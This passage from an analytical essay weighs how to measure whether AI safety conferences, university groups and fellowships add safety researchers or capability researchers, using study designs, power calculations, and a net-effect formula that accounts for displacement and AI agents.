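Another reader thought the design would have missed even a large effect. Most people at these conferences are already involved, and some are drifting away while others get more involved. If the conference slows the drift, average involvement could stay flat, as it did in the survey. One of the researchers replied that a real boost should have shown up because it would be strongest in the first six months and then fade. That reply is fair for effects that fade, but it doesn't account for someone who met a future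 employer at the conference two years ago.

Ollie Base, who works on events at the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the conferences mainly aim for concrete changes of plan and that much of their value probably comes from a few cases. If one attendee in fifty changed career, a sample of 38 would include fewer than one such person on average.

The study provides even less evidence on whether people went into safety or capability careers, because it included no question about where respondents worked. The nearest question was about applying to effective altruism organisations, and someone training models at a lab could have given the same answer as someone on the lab's safety team. Six months is also too short for most students to have started a job.

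Fodor and Tidmarsh recommend that larger conferences take about 60 borderline applicants and admit a random half. This would remove the doubts about the comparison group, but with 30 people on each side, a conference could reliably detect only very large effects, such as a rise from 10% to about 40%. Several conferences would have to pool their results to learn much about careers. In the discussion, one of the researchers also suggested comparing attendees with people who were admitted but didn't come, across many conferences. People who cancelled because they caught flu would make a good comparison, but not those who had just started at a lab.

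### Trials of careers advice and workshops

No one appears to have published a controlled study that followed the careers of an AI safety group's members. The closest studies in a related field are two randomised trials by Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals. One tested a one-hour careers call with 134 applicants, and the other tested a nine-week online course with 321. In each trial, about half the applicants were offered the service and the rest were not. The organisation registered its plans in advance and analysed everyone it had invited, including the many who never finished the course.

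After six months, people in the call group were about 10 percentage points more likely than those in the control group to say they had found a new role that they thought could help them do more for animals. People in the course group were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to report small changes to their long-term career plans. Neither service had a detectable effect on attitudes. That fits the idea that community-building works mostly through contacts and practical help, although people who apply for such advice may already hold the attitudes it would encourage.

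These results are shaky. More people dropped out of the control groups than out of the treated groups, so those who remained were no longer a fair comparison. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, the effects were about as large but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked participants up on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, and thought the results were promising. A safety group could do the same search and also record who does capability work.

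The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clearer thinking, randomised admission to an early programme in 2012. The two groups had 15 and 17 people, and a year later income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. The centre's next study had no control group. Keys explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that randomised admission is expensive because the centre would have to find people who want to come and then keep them away for a year. Among the 135 people who answered both before and about a year after a workshop, happiness rose by 0.19 standard deviations, while income did not change.

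The workshop may have made people happier, and the first trial may have been too small to show it, since a simple comparison would need about 430 people per group to detect an effect of that size. Or people may tend to sign up for a workshop when they feel stuck, and would have become happier anyway. Keys gives several reasons to doubt the second explanation, but a control group would have tested it directly.

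### Universities that gained a group in different years

Groups have a natural comparison in universities that don't have one yet. Suppose that one set of universities gained an AI safety group in 2022 and another set had none until 2026. A researcher could look up where graduates in computing, mathematics and physics from both sets were working three years after they left, for classes that graduated before 2022 and classes that graduated after. The estimate is

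effect = (G₂ − G₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where G is the share of graduates in some kind of work at the universities that gained a group, C is the share at the comparison universities, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Per 1,000 graduates | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work, universities that gained a group | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| Safety work, comparison universities | 1 | 3 | +2 |
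| Capability work, universities that gained a group | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Capability work, comparison universities | 12 | 33 | +21 |

The groups appear to have added 3 safety workers and 4 capability workers per 1,000 graduates. Someone who looked only at universities with groups would have attributed 25 capability workers per 1,000 graduates to the groups, even though universities without groups saw nearly the same rise.

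People who run groups often have before-and-after figures but no comparison group. *Joris P's quick takes* reports that effective altruism groups in a pilot with extra support averaged 32 applications to their introductory programmes, up from 14 the year before, and notes that full baseline data are missing. If similar groups without the support had gone from 14 to 25, the support would account for 7 of the 18 extra applications.

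The design covers every graduate, so it needs no membership list, and it also counts people who never joined the group but had a friend in it. But including everyone dilutes any effect. If 50 graduates in every 1,000 join a group, and joining raises the chance of safety work by 5 percentage points, the whole university's rate goes up by only 2.5 per 1,000. By the standards used for the lottery, detecting the safety effect in the table would take about 11,300 graduates in each of its four cells, and detecting the capability effect would take about 52,000. Graduates of the same university resemble each other, which raises these numbers further. Fifty universities with 500 relevant graduates a year would supply 75,000 in three years, and AI tools could do most of the searching for profiles.

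*Assembling thefacebook* (2015) used a similar comparison to study Facebook's early growth. It compared 34 colleges that got access to the site before the class of 2004 graduated with 66 that got it afterwards. The researchers worked out the dates from archived web pages, a company media kit and student newspapers, and found that the two groups of colleges were comparable in size, location and public or private status. Researchers could work out when safety groups started in the same way, from old club pages and announcements of the first reading group.

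Similar size and location would not be enough to make universities comparable here, because a safety group exists only if some students want one. Suppose enthusiasm for AI took off at one university in 2022, and students crowded into machine-learning courses, with some starting a safety club and many applying to frontier labs. The number taking lab jobs would then rise faster than elsewhere even if the club did nothing, and the formula would count the difference as the club's effect. The bias could equally make the club look better than it is, since students worried about AI might have gone into safety without it.

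The first check is whether the two sets of universities had parallel trends in the years before the groups began. In the table, capability work at the comparison universities grew from 12 to 33 people per 1,000, or 2.75 times. If the universities with groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, rather than by the same number, they would have reached 55. Their actual figure was 45, so under this assumption the groups reduced capability work by 10 people per 1,000, and the safety effect would shrink from 3 to 1. Data from several earlier classes might show which assumption fits better. If neither fits, more data won't make the estimate reliable.

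Universities that gained a group later are a better comparison than those that never had one, because they too eventually had students who wanted one, but they can be used only until their own group starts. Universities where somebody tried to start a group and failed for an unrelated reason, such as the organiser moving abroad, would be better still. Groups that collapse when their founder graduates offer another test. If a group leads people into safety or capability work, fewer people from its university should enter that work a few years after the group closes, even if interest in AI keeps growing.

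Even a clean result would measure only the effect of having a local group. Students at every university can read LessWrong or take BlueDot's course, so the comparison would not measure the effects of either.

### Randomised invitations

An organiser can avoid the problem of rising interest by sending personal invitations to a random half of a list of equally eligible students, such as everyone in the second year of a computing degree. The other half can still come if they hear about the group. Some years later, a researcher compares the jobs of everyone who was invited with the jobs of everyone who wasn't, whether or not they attended. Comparing attendees with non-attendees would reintroduce the selection effect.

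This test needs a large sample because most people ignore invitations. If an invitation raises attendance by 20 percentage points, and attending raises the chance of safety work by 5 points, the invited and uninvited groups will differ by only 1 point (20% of 5). Detecting a difference that small, such as a rise from 2% to 3%, takes about 3,800 people per group. Dividing the 1 point by 20% then gives the effect of attending, the same calculation used in the fuzzy design at Start-Up Chile.

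A more persuasive invitation would greatly reduce the number of people needed. If a phone call from an older student and a free dinner raised attendance by 40 points, the difference between the groups would be 2 points, and about 1,140 people per group would be enough to detect it. Smaller effects require far more people. If attending raises the chance of capability work by 2 points, and an invitation raises attendance by 20, the rate might rise only from 2% to 2.4%, which would take about 21,000 people per group to detect.

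The result would apply only to students who came because of the invitation, not to those who would have come anyway, such as a future founder of the club. The first group is the right one to study for a funder deciding whether to pay for more outreach.

Dividing by 20% also assumes that the invitation affects careers only by getting people to attend. An email about human extinction might change how a student thinks about AI even if she never goes, so the invitation's wording should be bland.

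### When invited students bring their friends

Students talk to each other, which could ruin the comparison. *The Role of Information and Social Interactions in Retirement Plan Decisions* (Duflo and Saez, 2003) describes a trial at a large American university that wanted more staff to join its voluntary pension plan. The researchers randomly chose departments, then randomly chose employees within them and offered those employees $20 to attend a benefits fair. According to the abstract, the offer multiplied attendance by more than five among employees who received it and tripled attendance among their colleagues who didn't.

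According to J-PAL's *Information and Social Interaction in Savings Decisions in the United States*, 21% of staff in the chosen departments went to the fair, compared with 5% elsewhere. A year later, enrolment in the plan was about 1.25 percentage points higher in those departments, or roughly 50 extra people out of 4,000. Staff in those departments who had received no offer were about as likely to enrol as colleagues who had, so a comparison only of people within the same department would have suggested that the $20 offer did almost nothing.

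Duflo and Saez offer three interpretations. Colleagues may have influenced one another, the fair may have affected people differently, or the reward may have changed how people responded to the fair. Any of these could happen with a safety club. A student who comes for the free dinner may take the discussion less seriously than the roommate she brings, who would count as uninvited.

To fix this, an organiser could copy their two-stage design, first picking some halls of residence at random and then inviting only half of the students in those halls. Comparing the uninvited students in the chosen halls with students in the other halls would measure the spillover, and comparing whole halls would measure the total effect. This design needs more people because students in the same hall tend to be alike. With 50 students per hall and a correlation of just 0.02 between hallmates' outcomes, the required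 sample rises from 3,800 to about 7,500 per group. It would also be unwise to use neighbouring halls.

A group can also influence people who never attend, so a study should measure this spillover as well as guard against it. If non-attendees follow friends from the group into an AI lab's model-training team, a critic would want them counted too.

### Years of follow-up

A first-year student invited in September 2027 would graduate in about 2031, and many who go into research would then spend several years on a PhD. A reasonable count of careers might not be possible until 2033, so Kidd's objection that a lottery takes too long would apply even more strongly. Inviting final-year and master's students would cut the wait to two or three years, although they have had more time to make up their minds.

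Researchers could also count internships and fellowships within the first year, as long as they look for both. Safety fellowships publish lists of participants and lab internships mostly don't, so a count based only on published lists would overstate the share of people going into safety.

The comparison between universities can start now, because several classes have already graduated from universities with AI safety groups. It's less reliable than a trial, but waiting until 2033 without trying it first would be hard to justify.

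### Setting the capability outcome in advance

As with a study of applicants, whoever runs either of these studies should define capability work before seeing any careers. Otherwise they could determine the result by their choice of definition, perhaps without noticing. Suppose each group has 3,800 students, and 76 uninvited students (2%) and 95 invited students end up in capability work under a strict definition. Suppose also that 20 of those 95 train models to follow instructions on a team called "alignment". Counting those 20 as safety researchers would change the result from 19 more capability researchers in the invited group to 1 fewer.

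Testing many outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. With 20 separate measures and no real effects, about one should pass the usual 5% test by chance, and a researcher who hadn't chosen a main outcome in advance could report that one as the main result. The plan should name one main safety outcome and one main capability outcome, say when the researcher will look people up, and explain how to classify ambiguous jobs. For the university comparison, it should also say whether the analysis assumes equal growth in numbers or in percentages, since that choice alone reversed the capability result in the invented table.

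### Results that would support each side

Defenders of open groups would have their strongest evidence if invitations increased safety work and reduced capability work, and critics would have theirs if invitations increased only capability work. If both increased, each side would be partly right, and they would still have to settle how much one capability researcher matters compared with one safety researcher. If neither changed and the study was large enough to rule out useful effects, critics would have to drop the claim that the groups produce capability researchers, and funders would have to justify funding the groups.

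The most likely result is less clear. Suppose a trial with 3,800 people per group finds that safety work rose from 2% to 3% while capability work stayed at 2%. The estimated effect of attending would be 5 percentage points for safety work, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 8.5, and zero for capability work, with an interval from about −3 to +3. This would be strong evidence against the claim that clubs send far more people into capability work than into safety, but it would not rule out that they send about two into capability work for every three into safety.

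## From job counts to a net effect

A study that measured both changes exactly would still leave open whether a programme had done any good. A club that sends two people into capability work for every three into safety could be a bargain or a disaster. That depends on who would have done those jobs otherwise, and on how much good or harm each person does. The net effect combines these parts:

N = S × (1 − p) × v − C × (1 − q) × h

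S is the number of people the programme added to safety work, p is displacement in safety jobs, and v is the value of one more safety worker. C and q are the corresponding numbers for capability work, and h is the harm from one more capability worker. S and C are effects of the programme, not job counts.

In case A of the invented cohort, the programme added 14 safety workers and took 6 people out of capability work, so C is −6 and both parts of the formula count in the programme's favour. As long as safety work does good and capability work does harm, the programme is beneficial whatever the weights. In case B, the programme added 30 people to safety work and 6 to capability work, so the weights determine whether its net effect is good or harmful.

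Suppose 60% of what the new safety workers contribute would have happened anyway, compared with 20% for the capability workers, and one safety worker does as much good as five capability workers do harm. The good then comes to 30 × 0.4 × 5 = 60 and the harm to 6 × 0.8 × 1 = 4.8, so the programme does as much good as keeping about 55 people out of capability work. The table shows how much each number alone would have to change to make the net effect zero.

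| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the net effect is zero |
|---|---|---|
| People added to safety work | 30 | 2.4 |
| Displacement in safety jobs | 60% | 97% |
| People added to capability work | 6 | 75 |
| Displacement in capability jobs | 20% | None |
| Value of a safety worker, in capability workers | 5 | 0.4 |

More capability workers can't reverse the sign on their own, because 64 of the 100 alumni do safety work and there can be at most 36 in capabilities. A lower value for each safety worker could reverse it, since nobody has measured that value and informed people's estimates differ by far more than the gap between 5 and 0.4. Two milder changes together would also make the net effect negative. If displacement in safety were 90% and one safety worker offset only one capability worker, the net effect would be 3 − 4.8, or −1.8.

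### Who else would have taken the safety job

Whether a new hire displaces someone else depends on what limits the team's hiring. If a team has money for five people and 40 good applicants, another good applicant may change which five it hires but won't add a sixth. If it has left a post empty for a year because nobody was good enough, an applicant who is good enough adds one person to the team.

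In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about who they need. They mostly described a shortage of supervisors. Plenty of talented juniors are entering the field, but a senior researcher can mentor only a few of them well. So even organisations with money tend to hire people who can choose their own research direction and work with little help. They most trust a reference from someone they know who has worked with the candidate. Some large organisations had room for more people but couldn't get approval for the posts.

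If this is right, displacement varies a lot between alumni of the same programme. An alumnus who still needs close supervision takes mentoring time that would have gone to somebody similar, so p is close to 100%. One who can work alone may fill a post that would have stayed empty. One who can supervise others makes room for further hires, so p is negative. In 2023 MATS could name three alumni who had started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, that were taking on new people.

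MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it hasn't formally checked how accurate its 2024 report on the same subject turned out to be. It also has an interest in the result, since interviewees described fellowships like its own as crucial to hiring. But the main finding is more credible because it is awkward for an organisation that mostly trains newcomers.

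Kairos gave a similar account in April 2026, reporting that many organisations get dozens of qualified applicants when they advertise a research job. For programme managers and other generalists, they often get hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who meet the core requirements. Kairos was launching a residency for generalists at the time, so it had a reason to stress that shortage. Still, dozens of qualified applicants for one research job are a strong sign of high displacement.

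Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026, which is also a lot for a field of a few thousand people. Some of them attend more than one programme and others will go back to a degree, but the field would still have to grow extremely fast to employ most of the rest. Kairos counts only about 300 fellows a year in programmes for people who don't want to do research.

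Żurek concludes that the field is short of senior researchers, experienced operations staff and probably security specialists. She still thinks additional programmes would be useful if they aimed at more senior people or at jobs that employers can't fill. On this view, a fellowship that turns a 35-year-old engineering manager into a research manager is more useful than one that produces another promising graduate, even though both count equally in a placement rate.

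Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there*, start from the opposite view, that access to technical talent is the bottleneck. They searched 403 consultancies that offer machine-learning services and together employ about 3.3 million people. From LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that roughly 1,100 of these employees could do serious machine-learning research, with an 80% interval from about 250 to 3,200. The method is rough, and when they tried it on Anthropic, it found only nine such people among 2,000 employees.

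They also gave eight firms a three-day task of making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and recommended five of them for safety work, two with conditions. This weakens the case that juniors are scarce. If a funder can hire competent engineers from a consultancy at $45 to $350 an hour, a fellowship graduate who does the same work is easier to replace. Even the highly competent firms wanted an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the research should achieve, which again points to a shortage of people who can set direction.

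Nobody has measured displacement directly. 80,000 Hours has probably come closest, noting that 15 of its headhunting placements involved candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering. That shows the introduction mattered to the candidate, but the employer might have hired somebody just as good a month later. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of the hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. Answering would take a manager two minutes, and a programme with 50 placements a year could have a usable estimate of p within a year.

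### People who miss out, and the jobs at the labs

An alumnus who takes a safety job may displace someone who then goes into capability work. In the example, 60% displacement is equivalent to 18 of the 30 new safety workers replacing someone equally good. If one in five of the people they replaced went into capability work, that would add 3.6 capability workers, or 2.9 after displacement at the labs. At a weight of five to one, this is a small correction that lowers the net effect from 55 to 52, but at one to one it would cut the net effect from 7.2 to 4.3.

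Nobody seems to have published good figures on where fellows who can't find a safety job end up. Some probably go to AI companies. But the employers MATS interviewed also said that candidates need to get better at navigating large production codebases and coordinating with other teams. Someone whose experience is a three-month research project may have no better chance with a lab's training team than with its safety team. Strong engineers are the fellows most likely to get capability jobs, but also the most likely to have had a safety offer.

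Suppose 1,000 of the 2026 graduates don't find safety work, and 100 of those take capability jobs they couldn't have got before their fellowship. If one safety researcher offsets five capability researchers, then 20 additional safety researchers would offset the 100, ignoring displacement. The 100 hardly matter if the fellowships added several hundred safety researchers, but they could be the larger effect if the fellowships mostly changed who got a fixed number of safety jobs.

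It is easier to judge whether a lab would have filled one of those posts anyway than to judge the effect on the whole industry. A company that pays as well as OpenAI will nearly always find somebody. If the runner-up would have done 90% as much, q is 90% and the six capability workers in the example count as 0.6. But a runner-up who misses out on the post probably goes to another AI company. If there are too few able engineers for all the companies that want them, each new engineer adds to the industry's total, even though any one post would have been filled without them. The same applies to safety, where a strong runner-up may well get the next job.

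The labs are also short of chips, which limits how much another engineer can add. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, reports that OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons. Computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of what was freed. When one project stops, others quickly use its chips, so a lab would probably leave few chips idle if one engineer never joined. This suggests high displacement on the capability side but doesn't prove it, because a better engineer can get more out of the same chips.

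### How many capability researchers one safety researcher is worth

In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS estimated that adding one median scholar to safety offsets adding 5 to 10 median capability researchers. It argued that most capability researchers do work that makes little difference and that safety has more easy discoveries left. MATS also thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capability researchers. At the low end of its estimate, five capability researchers would cancel out one safety scholar, so a cohort could have a net benefit by adding very few safety researchers.

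The weak point is the word "median". At least two former scholars have worked on pretraining at Anthropic, which is probably among the capability jobs furthest from the median. If nine in ten capability researchers have no effect on frontier AI and the tenth does all the harm, a pretraining engineer in that tenth is ten times as harmful as the average capability researcher. If 5 to 10 is the right weight for the average, the weight for this engineer is between 0.5 and 1. In the example, a weight of 0.5 leaves a net effect of 1.2, which a slightly more pessimistic estimate of displacement would make negative.

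The commenter who gave MATS's eight to one ratio of safety to capability alumni in a 2026 forum comment also revised the weight. They put the break-even point nearer to 100 median capability researchers for each median safety researcher, though they thought 10 wasn't crazy. They gave no calculation for the new number. It could be right, since more people now train models and each may matter less. But it is 10 to 20 times the earlier estimate, and at 100 to one the rest of the formula hardly affects the result. At that weight, a programme that added one safety researcher and 90 capability researchers would be doing good, before accounting for displacement.

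It would help to ask people who don't run a programme, such as safety leads at the labs, independent researchers and critics of the labs, how many additional pretraining engineers they would accept in exchange for one more safety researcher, and to publish the full range of answers. The answers would still be opinions, but readers could see how much a programme's verdict depended on whom it had asked. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers for a similar judgement in 2020, weighing people against donations.

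### Why the ratio of capability to safety researchers may mislead

The best-known argument for a high weight is that safety is neglected. In 2026 a reader of Coefficient Giving's case for capacity-building asked how much such work leads people into capability jobs and so brings powerful AI sooner. Another commenter replied with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sent 500 people to each side would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1 (10,500 to 1,500). The commenter thought the new ratio was much better, and considered an even split very pessimistic for MATS anyway.

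This reasoning relies on diminishing returns. Adding 500 recruits enlarges a safety field of 1,000 by 50% and a capability field of 10,000 by 5%. If each field's progress depends on its percentage growth, and a given percentage helps in safety as much as it hurts in capability, then one more safety researcher offsets 10 more capability researchers. That matches the top of MATS's 2023 range.

But the reader had asked about speed, and the reply was about the balance between capability and safety work. That ratio can improve even while AI progress gets much faster. If a programme added 5,000 people to capability work and 1,000 to safety, the ratio would fall from 10 to one to 7.5 to one, which looks nearly as good as the commenter's result. The capability workforce would also grow by 50%, which few people who worry about AI would welcome.

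Suppose that AI becomes dangerous after a fixed amount of capability research, which 10,000 people would complete in five years. With 10,500 people, it would take about three months less. If the 500 new safety researchers are as productive as the first 1,000, the safety field still does 43% more work before AI becomes dangerous, and the programme has helped. The commenter's conclusion therefore holds even if the programme speeds up capability research a good deal.

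It fails if the new safety researchers add little. Three months is about 5% of the time available, so the 500 have to raise the field's yearly output by at least 5% to make up for the time lost. Even a field that has grown by half could fall short of that if there aren't enough senior people to supervise the new researchers, or if most of them take jobs that others would have done equally well. The required increase is larger if the 500 capability recruits all go where they matter most. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 work on frontier models and the recruits join them, five years become four and safety output has to rise by 25%, although the headline ratio is 7 to one in every case.

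Extra researchers can't make up for some kinds of lost time. Governments need years to write and test a law, and some research has to wait for the results of earlier research. MATS said in 2023 that it was trying to get as much safety research as possible done in parallel, but that if there were more time, careful research in sequence would be more prudent, because growing the field quickly is itself a risk. Someone who thinks the world mainly needs time for its institutions to catch up should put a high value on those three months and give much less weight to the ratio of 7 to one.

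The commenter also thought that capability researchers who understand the risks are probably better than ones who don't, because they may switch to safety when new evidence appears. But they might also use what they learned about safety to build better products. If the first effect is larger, h is lower for an alumnus than for other people in the same job. Nobody has data on how often alumni in capability jobs switch to safety.

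### Safety research with side effects, and rare people

The formula treats v as positive, but some critics think that much of what programmes count as safety work helps the labs. A reader who answered the 7 to one argument said that research that makes today's models do what people want may also speed up the next generation. On this view, if the same methods then fail on systems much more capable than people, that research may have done mostly harm, and the people who did it should be counted as capability researchers. The reader no longer held the most extreme version of this view but knew people who did.

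The example's net effect stays positive even if many of the safety workers do harm. After displacement, the programme adds the equivalent of 12 safety workers. If some of them do as much harm as a capability worker and the rest are still worth five each, the net effect becomes negative only when more than nine of the 12 are harmful. In the invented cohort, 24 of the 64 safety workers are on lab safety teams. Someone who shares Remmelt Ellen's view of the labs and counts all 24 as harmful would put four or five of the 12 in the harmful group, and the net effect would still be well above zero. To show that the programme does harm, a critic would therefore have to argue that most safety research outside the labs is also harmful, or that it is worth very little.

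An average also doesn't show how the benefit is spread across people. A total of 60 could come from 12 people worth five each, or from 11 people worth one each and one worth 49. In the second case, the result depends mostly on whether that one person needed the programme. If she would have gone into safety anyway, the net effect falls from 55 to about 6. MATS used the median alumnus in both of its estimates, but that is the wrong person to look at when one person accounts for most of the total.

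A few rare people can also cause most of the harm, as the founders of the frontier labs did. Suppose that each added capability worker has a one in 500 chance of starting a company that does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary engineer. That adds 20 to each worker's expected harm, and the example goes from +55 to about −41. Both numbers are invented, but they show that a possibility too rare to appear in any study of a few hundred alumni can reverse the result. People in safety jobs may pose this risk too, since a survey taken before the frontier labs' founders started their companies might well have put some of them on the safety side. A funder who takes this risk seriously should pay attention to the few alumni who are raising money to build something, whatever their job titles.

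### When AI agents do the junior work

These numbers all describe a world in which people do the research, and that is changing quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so choosing more suitable tasks may explain part of the rise.

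The agents are much better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Watching a training run and reporting what went wrong is the sort of work a lab might give a new hire. If an agent will do it, the "someone equally good" who would have filled the post may be software, and displacement rises for junior people in both safety and capability work.

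Lab staff seem to think the last few people on a team add less than frontier agents do. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to these agents, and the median answer was 40% of its headcount. But people don't always do what they say in surveys, and the respondents were not the ones who would have had to leave.

A good researcher who directs agents may be more valuable than before, though. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few safety organisations outside the labs could spend that much on each employee. If agents multiply what a person can do, they will do so most at the organisations that can spend the most on them. The harm done by one more skilled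 hire at a lab could then grow relative to the good done by one at a small non-profit. Grants for computing would reduce that gap.

The employers MATS interviewed similarly expect demand for junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's plans to fall within two to five years, while demand grows for people who can judge which research is worth doing. They found senior engineers far better than juniors at using AI tools, because senior engineers notice when the generated code is badly designed and juniors often accept it. Technical teams still prefer researchers who can run experiments quickly within an existing programme. This is also the skill a ten-week fellowship can most easily teach, so fellowships may be training people for jobs that will become scarcer soon after they arrive.

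Safety research may take longer to automate than capability research. A lab can usually tell whether a change raises a model's test score, so an agent can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to tell whether a change has made a model honest or only better at appearing honest. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. If much of safety research has less clear goals, people with good judgement will stay scarce in safety for longer, which would raise v.

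OpenAI makes the opposite case, that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but it doesn't assume that safety will keep pace. It expects that as agents take over more tasks, computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate will hold back progress. For example, if a researcher spends half the day writing code and half waiting for chips, making the coding ten times faster raises total output by only about 80%. Another junior coder would add very little at such a lab, or on a safety team that was waiting for chips.

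Timing affects open groups most. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a reader who expects AI to surpass top experts in 2028 would already give less priority to early-stage recruitment. A first-year student who joins a club this autumn will not graduate until about 2030. Another commenter replied that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research, and that talented newcomers can use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge, so they don't need five years of training to be useful. That is plausible for policy and communications, but harder to reconcile with what employers told MATS about juniors who trust the code AI gives them.

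The worked example can show roughly how agents might change the net effect. Suppose agents raise displacement among safety hires from 60% to 90%, because most of the alumni are junior. Suppose also that the six who join the labs are skilled engineers, that agents triple the harm each of them does, and that their displacement stays at 20%. The safety side falls to 30 × 0.1 × 5 = 15 and the capability side rises to 6 × 0.8 × 3 = 14.4. The programme's net effect would fall from 55 to 0.6, even though it placed the same 100 people in the same jobs.
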